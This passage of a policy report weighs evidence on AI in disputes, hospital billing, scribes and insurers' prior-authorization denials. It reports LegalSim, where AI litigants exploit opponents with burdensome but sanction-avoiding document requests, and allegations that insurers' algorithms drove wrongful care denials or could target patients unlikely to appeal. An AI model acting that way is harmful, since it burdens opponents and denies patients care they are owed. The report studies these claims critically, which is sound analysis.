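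Suppose researchers give drafting software to 500 of 1,000 hospitals while the insurers have none. In the earlier contest example, a hospital's chance of winning rises from 50 to 91 percent when only the hospital has the software, so the trial would correctly measure a gain of 41 percentage points. That gain would disappear once every insurer had the software too. A larger trial of the same kind would make the 41-point estimate more precise but would not reveal that the gain is temporary.

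To measure what happens when everyone has AI, researchers would have to randomize whole disputes. They would give AI to neither side, only the claimant, only the opponent, or both, then count the filings and the hours that both sides and the adjudicator spent. This would still miss some reactions. An insurer might change its rules only after thousands of hospitals began to send longer appeals, so randomizing entire regions would be even better. Nobody seems to have run either experiment with real claims or lawsuits.

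### Simulated litigation

Simulations can put AI on both sides of a lawsuit at little cost. In *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025), a software plaintiff and a software defendant take turns choosing among 13 moves, such as requesting documents, filing a motion, offering a settlement or asking the judge to sanction the opponent. Some moves block others. For example, filing for bankruptcy stops motions and document requests for 60 turns. The judge is modeled as a set of probabilities. A lenient judge grants 65 percent of motions and seldom imposes sanctions, while a strict one grants 35 percent and imposes sanctions more readily.

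Badhe compared four kinds of player. One followed a human-written script. Another used the language model GPT-4o to choose each move. A third learned which general tactic to use, such as delay, and let GPT-4o choose the specific move. The last learned its moves by trial and error over 300 practice games. Each game also produced an "exploit score", which is higher when a player makes its opponent outspend it, ties the opponent up in work, or presses for a settlement with a weak case.

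| Player | Win rate (a settlement counts as half) | Exploit score, lenient judge | Exploit score, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | 25% | 23.2 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o with learned tactics | 57% | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Trial-and-error learner | 74% | 1.0 | 1.1 |

In one recorded game, a player alternated moderate document requests with settlement offers. Each request was small enough to avoid sanctions, but together they raised the opponent's costs. Badhe presents sequences like this as evidence that AI can find legal but harmful strategies on its own.

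The scores are weak support for that claim. Badhe's reward for the trial-and-error learner weighted extra burden on the opponent 20 times as heavily as extra burden on the learner itself, so some harmful behavior was to be expected. Yet the two players that learned had by far the lowest exploit scores, and the script, which learned nothing, had the highest. In this simulation, the players that won most often weren't the ones that imposed the most lopsided burdens. The winner's record is also doubtful, because the winner had practiced only against the script and, when every player faced every other, had an advantage only over the script.

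The average score was 24.6 under the mildest sanctions and 25.7 under the harshest, a difference well within the margin of error, so these results don't support Badhe's claim that stricter sanctions reliably reduced exploitation. The simulation's closest test of cheaper paperwork varies all costs and burdens together. The average score was 32.2 when they were 20 percent lower and 22.0 when they were 20 percent higher. Lower costs and burdens may therefore encourage more aggressive play, but the margins of error overlap so widely that chance could explain the difference.

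LegalSim leaves out much of real litigation. The players don't argue about facts or law, nobody has to read what they file, and the judge never gets tired or learns to distrust a party. Badhe acknowledges that nobody has checked the results against real cases. The simulation can't predict how much waste AI will cause, but a court could use something like it to look for loopholes in a new rule before adopting it.

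### Bargaining with AI on every side

Bargaining games test the more hopeful possibility that AI helps opponents reach agreement. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade colored chips in groups of three. Each color was worth a different amount to each player, so a trade could benefit both sides, but players knew only their own values. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined.

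Every group played three games, each with a different form of help from the same AI model. An "advisor" suggested a move, a "coach" commented on the player's own plan, and a "delegate" made the move itself. Players could ignore the help on any turn. The researchers measured each group's total gain as a share of the largest gain possible.

In an earlier experiment, groups without AI reached 53.7 percent. Access to the delegate added 8.4 percentage points, the coach 2.6 and the advisor 0.6. Only the delegate's effect was large enough to stand out, but after correction for testing three tools, chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about one time in ten. The comparison is also weaker than a randomized one because the groups without AI came from the earlier experiment, although it used the same recruitment rules and pay.

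Players still preferred the advisor. 44 percent would choose it for another game, compared with 19 percent for the delegate. They often changed the advisor's suggestions into the even, cautious swaps that people tend to make without help. When delegates were available, even the trades that people proposed themselves created more value. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the delegates' better offers, which led everyone in the group to propose better trades.

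All three players in a group had the same tool, so the experiment captured how people react to one another's use of AI, which the drafting and scribe trials could not. But players in the chip game gain by finding trades that help both sides. In a dispute over a bill, both sides can gain only by spending less on the dispute. The game has no such spending to cut, since offers are free and no adjudicator reads them. It is more like a hospital and an insurer negotiating next year's contract than an appeal of a denied claim.

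Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, tested a conflict more like a billing dispute. In a competition, 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held about 120,000 negotiations with each other over a used chair, a lease and a job offer. Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached deals more often but got less from the deals they made, while agents with dominant instructions got more.

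The chair negotiation is the closest match to a disputed bill, because only the price is at issue. A company choosing instructions for its claims negotiator would face the same choice between more deals and better terms, but it might choose differently because the consequences of failure differ. A buyer who can't agree on a price for a chair can look for another one, but a hospital that can't agree on a bill has to appeal, sue or give up. The insurer keeps the money in the meantime, so it has less reason to be friendly.

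### Whether AI settles disputes sooner

In the earlier contest example with cheap drafting on both sides, settling for an even split on the first day would avoid nearly all of the $15,000 cost and leave each party $2,500 better off on average. If AI negotiators made early settlements like this more common, that would strongly support the view that AI reduces waste.

None of these experiments shows that AI agents reach agreement faster than people do. The chip game always lasts nine turns. LegalSim allows settlements but has no human litigants for comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues scored agents partly on how few turns they needed to agree, but the agents faced each other or human opponents, so there are no pairs of people to compare them with. The number of turns is also a poor measure of speed for software that can exchange twenty offers in a minute. The cost of a dispute depends more on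 whether the parties agree before they pay for filings and before anyone has to read them.

AI may also lead to negotiations that would not otherwise have happened. Vaccaro and colleagues note that since 2022, Walmart has used software to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled individually. A hospital could likewise use software to bargain with an insurer over a $50 underpayment that the hospital now writes off. If the two companies' programs settle the matter in seconds, money changes hands at almost no cost. But if they fail to agree and the hospital appeals, the insurer has to review a dispute that would not have existed before.

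## Insurance claims data on AI-assisted medical billing

Insurers' payment records cover millions of real patients, more than any experiment could, but a claim doesn't show whether software helped write it. Since March 2026, insurers have used these records to argue that AI is making care more expensive. Hospitals answer that their bills have become more accurate.

### How a bill can grow while care stays the same

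Suppose a woman loses more blood than usual when giving birth in a hospital. A routine test the next morning shows low hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Her doctor recommends iron tablets, and she goes home on schedule. In the past, the doctor might not have noted the result, or the coder might have overlooked it. AI coding software checks every laboratory result and would suggest adding acute posthemorrhagic anemia (anemia from heavy bleeding) as a secondary diagnosis, meaning a condition other than the main reason for the stay.

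If hospital staff accept the suggestion, the stay can move to a higher-paying group. At the $7,000 base rate used earlier, an increase in the group's weight from 0.7 to 0.9 would raise the payment from $4,900 to $6,300. The patient got the same test and tablets, so the extra $1,400 is a transfer from the insurer to the hospital. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of American health insurers, argues that diagnoses based on "single laboratory values" are especially easy for AI to find, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026).

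An AI scribe's note on an office visit may record that the doctor also asked about the patient's diabetes and considered changing a prescription, which can justify billing level 4 instead of level 3. According to PwC's *Medical cost trend*, a consultancy's yearly forecast of insurers' costs, fuller notes lead to more recorded diagnoses for similar visits, which lead to higher billing levels and payment groups, and so to larger payments. Prices and the number of visits don't change, so an insurer that tracks only those two can't tell why its costs are rising.

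The larger bill may also be correct. If the woman's hemoglobin was low enough, she did have anemia, a diagnosis the hospital used to leave off the bill.

### The March 2026 analysis of hospital stays

The insurers' most detailed evidence comes from *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work for Blue Health Intelligence, the association's data-analytics partner. They studied hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025 covered by Blue Cross plans with about 62 million members, and counted a stay as complex if its payment group required a complication or an additional illness.

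The share of complex stays rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent in the tenth of hospitals where complexity grew fastest, and from 51.2 to 55.4 percent in the other hospitals. Inpatient costs per member grew by about 9 percent between 2023 and 2024, and Wennberg and colleagues attribute roughly a fifth of that growth to coding.

To estimate the cost, they compared actual spending in 2024–25 with what the plans would have spent if the share of complex stays had remained at its 2022–23 level. Suppose the plans pay $4,900 for a simple stay and $9,100 for a complex one. If complex stays rise from 50 to 54 out of every hundred, the plans pay $16,800 more for those hundred stays. The method attributes the whole increase to coding because it has no separate measure of how sick the patients were.

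The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's own account, *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, gives the national totals. About $663 million of inpatient spending "may be tied" to AI coding tools, and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending may be linked to more aggressive coding. Together these make up the more than $2 billion that PYMNTS cited. Both amounts are transfers, except for any part that paid for additional care. The larger outpatient estimate is harder to assess because Wennberg and colleagues explain only how they analyzed hospital stays.

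The evidence that AI caused the increase is indirect. The association identified some AI users from public announcements by hospitals or software companies. After one facility announced its switch to AI, its complexity rating rose by 6.7 percent, compared with 0.9 percent at other facilities in the state. The association then found other hospitals nationwide whose bills followed the same pattern, but those hospitals may not have used AI, since their bills could have risen for other reasons.

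The timing of the increase only loosely matches hospitals' adoption of AI. Wennberg and colleagues treat 2022–23 as a baseline from before hospitals widely adopted AI. But more than half of the increase at the fastest-growing hospitals came during that baseline, and their complex share had reached 54.2 percent by the last quarter of 2023. Some of those hospitals may have adopted AI early. The association cites a 2023 survey in which 46 percent of hospitals and health systems already used AI in billing, coding and claims. But if nearly half of hospitals used AI during the baseline, comparing that period with later years can't isolate AI's effect.

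### Anemia after childbirth

The maternity figures are more persuasive because they concern one diagnosis and one common treatment. Wennberg and colleagues put hospitals where use of the anemia diagnosis had grown by more than 30 percent in one group and the rest in another.

| Share of maternity stays | Early 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals: anemia diagnosis | 4.0% | 12.3% |
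| Fast-growing hospitals: blood transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anemia diagnosis | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: blood transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

In HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), Shawn Stack of HFMA objects that doctors treat many cases of postpartum anemia with iron, medication or observation, so the lack of a transfusion doesn't make the diagnosis wrong. The other hospitals gave only about one transfusion for every seven diagnoses, which supports his point. But if the added diagnoses had been as serious as those at the other hospitals, the fast-growing hospitals would have given about 1.2 more transfusions per hundred births, rather than 0.4 more. The added cases were probably milder on average, or some of them weren't anemia.

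The fast-growing hospitals also started at about half the others' rate. The claims can't show whether about 8 percent is the right rate, but if it is, the first half of these hospitals' increase corrected an omission and the second half took them above the right rate.

One Blue Cross plan went further and read the charts at an extreme outlier, a hospital system where the anemia diagnosis rose from 2.9 to 23.5 percent of maternity stays between 2022 and 2024. The plan and its obstetrician found that fewer than 20 percent of the audited cases met clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, fewer than 4.7 percent of the mothers had the condition, so the system had been missing a few cases and then added many false diagnoses.

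This is the Blue Cross material's best evidence of inflated bills, but the insurer chose the hospital, the reviewer and the criteria. The same reviewer might also have rejected many diagnoses at an ordinary hospital. An audit of both hospitals by someone who didn't know which was which would be more convincing.

The sums in the maternity analysis are small. Wennberg and colleagues estimate that the one diagnosis added $22 million over the period they studied, while the association reports the same amount for a single year. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee's *Why AI in medical billing matters for health care costs* reports that the insurer's costs for a blood problem in new mothers rose by more than $2.6 million between 2021 and 2024, with little change in treatment. Both figures are transfers to hospitals and could include payment for real illness that hospitals used to leave off the bill.

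### The September 2026 estimate

In September the association published a second estimate, of $942 million. Niasse (2026), in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, reports that the estimate compares hospital stays in 2024 and 2025 with those in 2023, and that secondary diagnoses account for $653 million of the total. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55 percent between early 2023 and late 2025, and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose by 33 percent. Diagnoses of anemia also rose, but transfusions did not.

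| | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatient estimate | $663 million | $942 million |
| Outpatient estimate | At least $1.67 billion | None |
| Claims studied | April 2022 to March 2025 | 2023 to 2025 |
| Baseline | 2022–23 | 2023 |
| Members | About 62 million in participating plans | Blue Cross companies, which cover over 100 million |
| Evidence of AI use | Public announcements and timing | Timing |

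The two totals are therefore not comparable. The second estimate leaves out outpatient care, so the difference between $2.33 billion and $942 million doesn't mean the problem shrank. The $663 million and $942 million figures have different baselines and membership, so the increase doesn't show that the problem grew. Adding the two estimates would count some of the same stays twice.

Neither analysis measures AI use directly. The September release reports that complex coding grew while more than 60 percent of hospital systems began using AI coding tools. But, as Bot Mutiny points out, it names no hospital or software company and doesn't establish that any particular diagnosis was wrong. The association's officials made more careful claims than the headlines did. Luke Chalker, who oversees its data science, said that several factors affect coding and that AI was "playing a role". Razia Hashmi,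 its head of clinical affairs, accepted that there could be "an element of correct coding" but thought technology-assisted upcoding was more likely, according to Muoio (2026), in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*.

Spread over 100 million people, $942 million is about $4.70 per person per year. That is a transfer to hospitals from people who pay premiums, whether the diagnoses were right or wrong. Neither analysis measured what hospitals spent to find the diagnoses or what insurers spent to check them. Wennberg and colleagues mention a seller of coding software that promises hospitals $5 for every $1 they spend. If hospitals had obtained the whole $942 million at that rate, they would have spent about $190 million. A sales claim is a poor basis for an estimate, but it suggests the waste could be much smaller than the transfer.

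### Scribes and office visits

Trilliant Health used claims from many insurers for 2018 to 2024 to study office visits at six large health systems that had announced they were adopting AI scribes. The share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7.4 to 11.8 percentage points for existing patients and by 13.5 to 19.5 points for new patients.

The study had no comparison group of systems without scribes. Nationally, the level 4 share for existing patients in doctors' offices was already rising by about 1.3 percentage points a year, which would come to 7.8 points over six years. The increases at three of the six systems were within half a point of that, though the comparison is rough because the national figure leaves out level 5. Most of the study period also came before scribes spread quickly, and the period includes the 2021 change in billing rules.

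Trilliant Health considers fraud unlikely because it would require software makers, or doctors at unrelated systems, to conspire. But hospitals that buy similar software to increase revenue could all start billing more without any agreement, and bills can be too high without anyone intending fraud. The pattern across illnesses is more informative, because software that simply pushed every visit up a level wouldn't lower the share of visits billed at high levels for any illness. Between 2021 and 2024, that share rose from 63.1 to 72.6 percent for existing patients' visits for mental disorders, but fell from 64.1 to 59.0 percent for new patients' visits for eye diseases.

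Trilliant Health also warns that a difference of $10 to $40 per visit could add up to millions of dollars in "wasteful expenditures". But even if the higher billing level was unjustified, the extra money is a transfer from payers to providers.

In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) followed 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), from January 2023 to April 2025. Of these, 698 adopted an AI scribe. The other 867 did not, and they provided the comparison group that Trilliant Health lacked.

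Physicians with a scribe increased their weekly billing by 1.81 relative value units more than the other physicians did, and insurers did not deny a larger share of their claims. At Medicare's 2025 rates, this difference is worth $3,044 a year per physician, assuming 52 working weeks.

Part of that increase came from seeing more patients, and part from billing more for each visit. Physicians with a scribe had 0.80 more visits a week and billed 0.04 more units per visit, equivalent to billing one extra unit for about four visits in every hundred. The study's 1.9 million visits average roughly ten a week per physician, so the higher value per visit adds about 0.4 units a week and the extra visits account for the other 1.4. If a physician sees fifteen patients in a normal working week, the higher value per visit adds 0.6 units.

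| Source of the increase | Units a week | Dollars a year | What the money is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher value per visit | About 0.4–0.6 | About $700–1,000 | A transfer, unless doctors did more in each visit |
| More visits | About 1.2–1.4 | About $2,000–2,400 | Payment for additional care |

The split is approximate, partly because the true number of extra visits could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.56 a week. Still, most of the added revenue probably paid for additional care, which uses doctors' time and may well be worth it to patients. The scribe also uses resources, whether or not the added revenue paid for more care, and the $3,044 doesn't include its price.

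UCSF's physicians chose whether to use an AI scribe, and those who expected to earn more from it may have been the most eager to use one. However, adopters and non-adopters followed similar trends before adoption. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether the higher value per visit reflected more services, more accurate coding or upcoding.

According to Wennberg and colleagues, one software company tells hospitals that its scribe brings in an additional $13,000 per clinician each year, over four times the UCSF estimate of $3,044. Both figures are revenue, not savings. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite a report from the scribe maker Abridge that physicians at Riverside Health in Virginia billed 11 percent more work units. They also cite a study at Texas Oncology in which the average number of diagnoses recorded per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. Companies have a reason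 to publicize their most successful customers, so the UCSF figure is probably a better guide to what a typical hospital would gain.

### The hospitals' reply

Hospitals first answer that they used to bill for too little. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that busy doctors omit long-standing conditions or describe difficult decisions in a few words. Trilliant Health adds that some may have billed low because they feared the False Claims Act, the federal law against fraudulent bills to the government. Software companies say their tools correct years of such omissions, according to LaPointe.

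The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also says that hospital patients are sicker on average because the population is aging, chronic disease is spreading, and simpler treatment has moved out of hospitals. It adds that changes in coding rules have altered which levels and diagnoses doctors report, that clinicians and hospitals have legal and contractual duties to code correctly, and that people check what the software suggests.

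The move to outpatient care could substantially raise the share of complex stays without any change in coding. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 stays, half of them complex, and 100 of the simple ones become outpatient procedures. The complex share rises from 50 to 55.6 percent. That is a larger increase than the 4.2 points at most hospitals in the March analysis, whose method would count the change as a cost of coding. But for outpatient care to explain the increase at the fastest-growing hospitals, about two in five simple stays would have had to disappear within three years, which is hard to believe. The explanation also does not fit the maternity figures, because births have not moved out of hospitals on anything like that scale.

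The evidence that patients are sicker is weaker than it looks. The association reports that hospitals' case-mix index, which it describes as a standard measure of how sick patients are, rose by about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024. But that index is the average weight of a hospital's payment groups, which depend on the diagnoses that hospitals report, so it would also rise if hospitals coded more aggressively. The association also attributes 19 percent of the growth in hospitals' expenses over those years to sicker patients. Expenses are better evidence than codes, unless the association used the same index to calculate that share.

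Aging explains less of the Blue Cross figures than it would of Medicare's, since most people with commercial insurance are under 65. Rule changes matter most for office visits. In DHI's *Is AI-driven coding fueling a rise in healthcare costs?* (2026), a digital-health trade article, the hospital association's Jennifer Holloman says the March research did not account for rule changes that may have shifted the mix of visit codes. This is a fair objection to the $1.67 billion outpatient estimate, but rule changes do little to explain why anemia diagnoses tripled at some hospitals and barely changed at others.

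Finally, the hospitals argue that insurers upcode too. The government pays a Medicare Advantage plan a fixed amount per member, and pays more for members with more recorded illnesses. The American Hospital Association accuses insurers of presenting members as sick when they collect from the government, but presenting the same members as healthy when they pay hospitals. It cites a 2025 report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, which found that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. Taxpayers fund these overpayments, which are many times larger than either Blue Cross estimate.

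The accusation shows that the payment system rewards whoever adds diagnoses, and that insurers sometimes have reason to want fuller notes. A scribe that records an old kidney problem can raise a Medicare Advantage plan's income, but the same note may cost a commercial insurer money. The accusation doesn't show that hospitals' bills are accurate.

### Data that would separate correction from inflation

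Claims data alone can't show whether AI software is adding real diagnoses that would otherwise have been left off the bill or illnesses the patient doesn't have, because both look the same on a claim. To help distinguish them, researchers would need to know when each hospital turned the software on and which diagnoses it suggested, and compare this information with laboratory results and patients' charts.

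| What to measure | If AI mostly corrects omissions | If AI mostly inflates bills |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses that don't affect payment | Rise about as fast as those that do | Rise much less |
| Unsupported diagnoses that the software removes | Many | Few |
| Hemoglobin of patients newly coded as anemic | Mostly below the clinical threshold | Often above it |
| Added diagnoses in an independent chart review | Most meet the criteria | Many fail |

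The second test seems especially useful. Mistakes in hand coding make some bills too high and others too low, so software that does nothing but improve accuracy should sometimes lower a bill. Researchers could run all four tests at hospitals that adopted the software at different times, and include hospitals without it to account for sicker patients and new rules.

Like Medicare's audits, a chart review depends on an accurate chart, and AI may have helped write it. Dai and colleagues suggest comparing recordings of randomly chosen visits with the signed notes. Trilliant Health thinks such audits would be easy because AI scribes record the entire visit. But some scribes don't store the recordings, according to GAO. It also found few independent studies of the tools' accuracy. Amol Navathe, a physician and health-policy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told DHI that the government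 should first require regular reporting of data on AI tools, as it does for drugs after they go on sale.

Hospitals can be overpaid even if every diagnosis they record is accurate. According to Bot Mutiny, Christopher Whaley, an economist at Brown University who studies hospital coding, told CNBC that many added diagnoses are legitimate but that some make no difference to the patient's care. Suppose hospitals receive $9,100 for each patient in a payment group because past patients in that group cost about that much to treat. If hospitals start adding mild cases that cost $5,000, they collect $4,100 more than the cost of care for each one until the insurer or Medicare recalculates the rate. A lower rate would then match the new average cost, but it would underpay hospitals that still record only serious cases.

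### Automatic downcoding and lower rates

Some insurers are already downcoding visits, or paying for them at a lower level than billed, without waiting for better data. According to Dai and colleagues, Cigna began in October 2025 to pay many level 4 and 5 visits at one level lower unless the records clearly support the higher level, and Aetna Better Health applies similar reviews. The UCSF study ended six months before Cigna's policy began, so its finding on denials may not hold today. Insurers also may not record downcoded claims as denials.

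The American Hospital Association says such programs often cut payments automatically, without anyone reviewing the patient's records, and that insurers often reverse the cuts after an appeal. Chalker told CNBC that a qualified clinician always reviews Blue Cross companies' clinical denials, but a rule that lowers a visit's billing level by one may not count as a clinical denial.

When an insurer lowers a visit by one billing level, the cut is often too small to contest. If it pays $100 for a $130 visit, the doctor has $30 to recover. If an appeal costs the $17 that Dunn and colleagues estimated for resubmitting a commercial claim, it makes sense only with at least a 57 percent chance of winning. Many unjustified cuts would therefore stand, and insurers would keep money they owe doctors. If AI lowered the cost of an appeal to $1.70, a 6 percent chance would be enough. Doctors would recover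 more of that money, but insurers would have to answer many more appeals, most of them possibly without merit.

Insurers can also lower the basic rates in their next contracts, which Dai and colleagues expect to erode the gains from AI scribes over time. Small practices and clinics for poor patients are the most likely to adopt late, so they could miss the higher payments and still receive the lower rates. DHI's *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) likewise warns that large systems have the staff to adjust the tools and defend their bills.

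These countermoves could hide the transfer in the claims data without removing the waste. Suppose hospitals spend $20 million a year on software that raises their bills by $100 million, and insurers spend $10 million a year on software that cuts payments by the same amount. Total payments would not change, so an analyst who looked only at claims would find no problem, even though the two sides had wasted $30 million a year. PHTI reports that health plans have started making across-the-board payment cuts of this kind and that their effect is not yet known.

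### What insurers expect to pay in 2027

PwC surveyed and interviewed actuaries, who estimate insurers' future costs, at 27 health plans with more than 110 million members. It projects that the cost of treating the same patients under the same benefits will rise in 2027 by 9.0 percent for employers' plans and 8.5 percent for plans that individuals buy.

Nearly 70 percent of those surveyed ranked AI documentation and coding among the three main causes of higher costs, and about 20 percent ranked it first. PwC also puts it first on its own list, which ranks causes by how far they are likely to push costs above the historical trend, not by dollars. DHI explains that labor, supplies and the overall use of care account for more of the 9 percent than AI does. PwC doesn't say how many of the nine percentage points come from AI.

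The survey is also not fully independent evidence, because PwC supports the actuaries' ranking with the same Blue Cross figures on anemia and the same UCSF study. Actuaries can see their own companies' claims, which outsiders can't, but they also struggle to tell whether patients are sicker or their notes are more complete.

The projected increase includes both transfers, such as higher payments for the same stay, and real uses of resources, such as additional care. PwC also lists payment disputes. Doctors, hospitals and insurers filed 2.6 million cases in 2025 under a federal arbitration system for out-of-network bills, and the doctors and hospitals won 88 percent of them. The awards are transfers, but preparing and deciding the cases takes labor.

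Mehmet Oz, who runs the agency in charge of Medicare, expects AI to "turbocharge" billing and raise costs in the short term, but he thinks long-term savings will make up for it (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

Insurers use projections like PwC's to set the next year's premiums, so an overestimate can make premiums too high. If actuaries assume that AI coding will add one percentage point to cost growth and it adds none, a member whose plan costs $10,000 pays about $100 too much. That $100 is a transfer to the insurer, although some rules limit how much of it insurers can keep by requiring them to spend a set share of premiums on care.

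## Surveys, audits and cases on AI in prior authorization and claim denials

Disputes over how a hospital coded its bill come after treatment and mostly decide who pays, but prior authorization comes before treatment, so a refusal can keep the patient from getting it. Wrong refusals and wrong approvals can therefore do far more harm than the paperwork.

### How a request moves today

Suppose a doctor wants to give a patient with back pain a steroid injection near the spine. The clinic's software checks whether the insurer requires approval, copies the relevant findings from the chart and drafts a request, which an employee reads and sends. The insurer's software compares the request with the coverage rules and can approve it within seconds if it meets them. Otherwise a nurse or doctor at the insurer reviews it.

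If the insurer refuses, the clinic's software can draft an appeal from the refusal letter and the chart. Patients can also file their own appeals, and companies such as Claimable use AI to write the letters. Software may summarize the appeal for the insurer, but a person is still supposed to decide it. People still examine the patient, sign the refusals and argue by telephone when the clinic's doctor and the insurer's doctor disagree.

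However, a reviewer's signature doesn't guarantee much thought. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations staff who had read insurers' internal documents, warns that reviewers may feel pressure to accept the software's recommendations.

### What insurers and doctors report

In 2025 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state insurance regulators, published a survey of 93 health insurers in 16 states. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), 84 percent used AI or machine learning for some purpose. Among sellers of individual major medical insurance, 68 percent were using or exploring the technology to approve prior authorization requests. That figure could include companies that had only discussed buying a system as well as those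 with a working one.

NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) also lists systems already in production. The figures are 29 percent for prior authorization, 37 percent for pricing and plan design, 62 percent for deciding claims, and 70 percent for a broader category that includes utilization management (checking whether care is necessary). Some insurers may have counted prior authorization software in that broader category. These figures don't show how often the software's advice leads to a refusal.

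In a survey of 1,000 doctors, 61 percent said they were concerned that insurers' use of AI was increasing denials, according to the American Medical Association's *Physicians concerned AI increases prior authorization denials*. The association's *How AI is leading to more prior authorization denials* reports that 82 percent said prior authorization sometimes leads patients to abandon treatment. According to the North Carolina Medical Society, 23 percent said prior authorization had led to a patient's hospitalization.

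These are percentages of doctors rather than patients, so a doctor who has seen one such hospitalization counts as much as a doctor who sees one every month. Doctors also rarely know whether software played a part in a refusal. The association published a newer survey in May 2026. Two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cited it in a letter to the insurer Humana, writing that most providers believe predictive technology will increase denials or already has. That statement combines providers who expect an increase with those who believe it has already happened.

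Hospitals' counts of denials are better evidence than opinions, but they don't show why denials rise. CommonSpirit Health, a large hospital system, had 7 percent more denials in the first nine months of its 2026 fiscal year than a year earlier, according to The Hertel Report. Its insurers may have used more AI, required approval for more services or received more requests.

### The case for faster approvals

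Insurers' best argument is speed. According to California Insider, a spokesman for CVS Health, which owns the insurer Aetna, said it approves more than 95 percent of eligible requests within 24 hours, many of them instantly. Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025) reports that insurers said at a regulators' meeting that AI could also help them reduce the number of procedures that need approval. In UnitedHealthcare's internal tests, machine assistance shortened each review by six to ten minutes, according to the documents the Senate staff obtained.

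These are companies' own figures, and "eligible" may exclude the difficult requests. But most requests aren't difficult. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health-policy research organization KFF, shows that these insurers fully approved more than 92 percent of requests. Patients benefit when approval takes seconds instead of days, even if nobody's costs fall.

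If a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, saving six minutes on each of the 52.8 million requests would be worth about $320 million a year. Insurers could cancel that saving by requiring approval more often. At PHTI's estimate of $60–80 per request for both sides together, four or five million additional requests, an increase of 8 to 10 percent, would be enough.

The Senate documents show why an insurer might do so. Between 2019 and 2022, CVS increased the number of requests it reviewed for post-acute care (nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay) by 57.5 percent. Its enrollment grew by about 40 percent, so it reviewed about 12 percent more requests per member. At a 2022 meeting about automation, CVS shelved a plan to require fewer authorizations because it would have lost too much of the savings from denials.

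Nationally, though, KFF found 1.7 prior authorization requests per Medicare Advantage member in both 2019 and 2024, so easier reviewing had not produced a general surge in requests by then. The figures end before the most capable AI tools arrived, and they don't measure how long each request was or how much work it took.

### Where the sixteenfold claim comes from

The American Medical Association's first release also mentions accusations that AI tools produce denial rates up to 16 times higher than typical. The North Carolina Medical Society says a Senate report found that AI denied claims up to 16 times more often than human reviewers did.

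The Senate report contains no such comparison. It shows that Humana's 2022 denial rate for post-acute care was more than 16 times its rate for all requests. Long stays in specialized hospitals are expensive and insurers often dispute them, so the gap could exist without any software. The staff also wrote that their evidence did not show how much Humana used automation to deny requests.

Their documents on UnitedHealthcare come closer to showing an effect of automation. The company's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, while it was automating its reviews. But 2020 is a poor baseline, because insurers could suspend their authorization requirements during the pandemic. An internal test provides more direct evidence. According to minutes from 2021, an automated model made reviews faster and raised the denial rate, because the first reviewers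 had missed evidence against some requests. If that explanation is right, the model made the decisions more accurate, but nobody outside the company has checked it.

In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed a more worrying project, which would use machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to approve strong requests immediately, but it could also use them to refuse patients who were unlikely to appeal.

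### The lawsuits

In the best-known lawsuit, filed in November 2023, the plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of relying improperly on nH Predict, an algorithm from its subsidiary naviHealth, to refuse post-acute care (Testimony to the North Dakota Legislature, 2025). Also in 2023, patients sued Cigna and Humana over automated denials.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but let the plaintiffs pursue breach of contract. They argue that the company had promised that clinical staff would make decisions. The ruling doesn't establish that nH Predict made the decisions, or that the decisions were bad. The case could still show how often reviewers overruled the algorithm, which no survey has measured.

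The complaint alleges an error rate of more than 90 percent, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. But people presumably appeal the denials they have the best chance of overturning.

### Counting denials and appeals

KFF found that Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7 percent of the total. The denial rate fell from 7.4 percent in 2022 to 6.4 percent in 2023 before rising in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the 2024 denials, up from 7.5 percent in 2019, and won 80.7 percent of those appeals at least in part.

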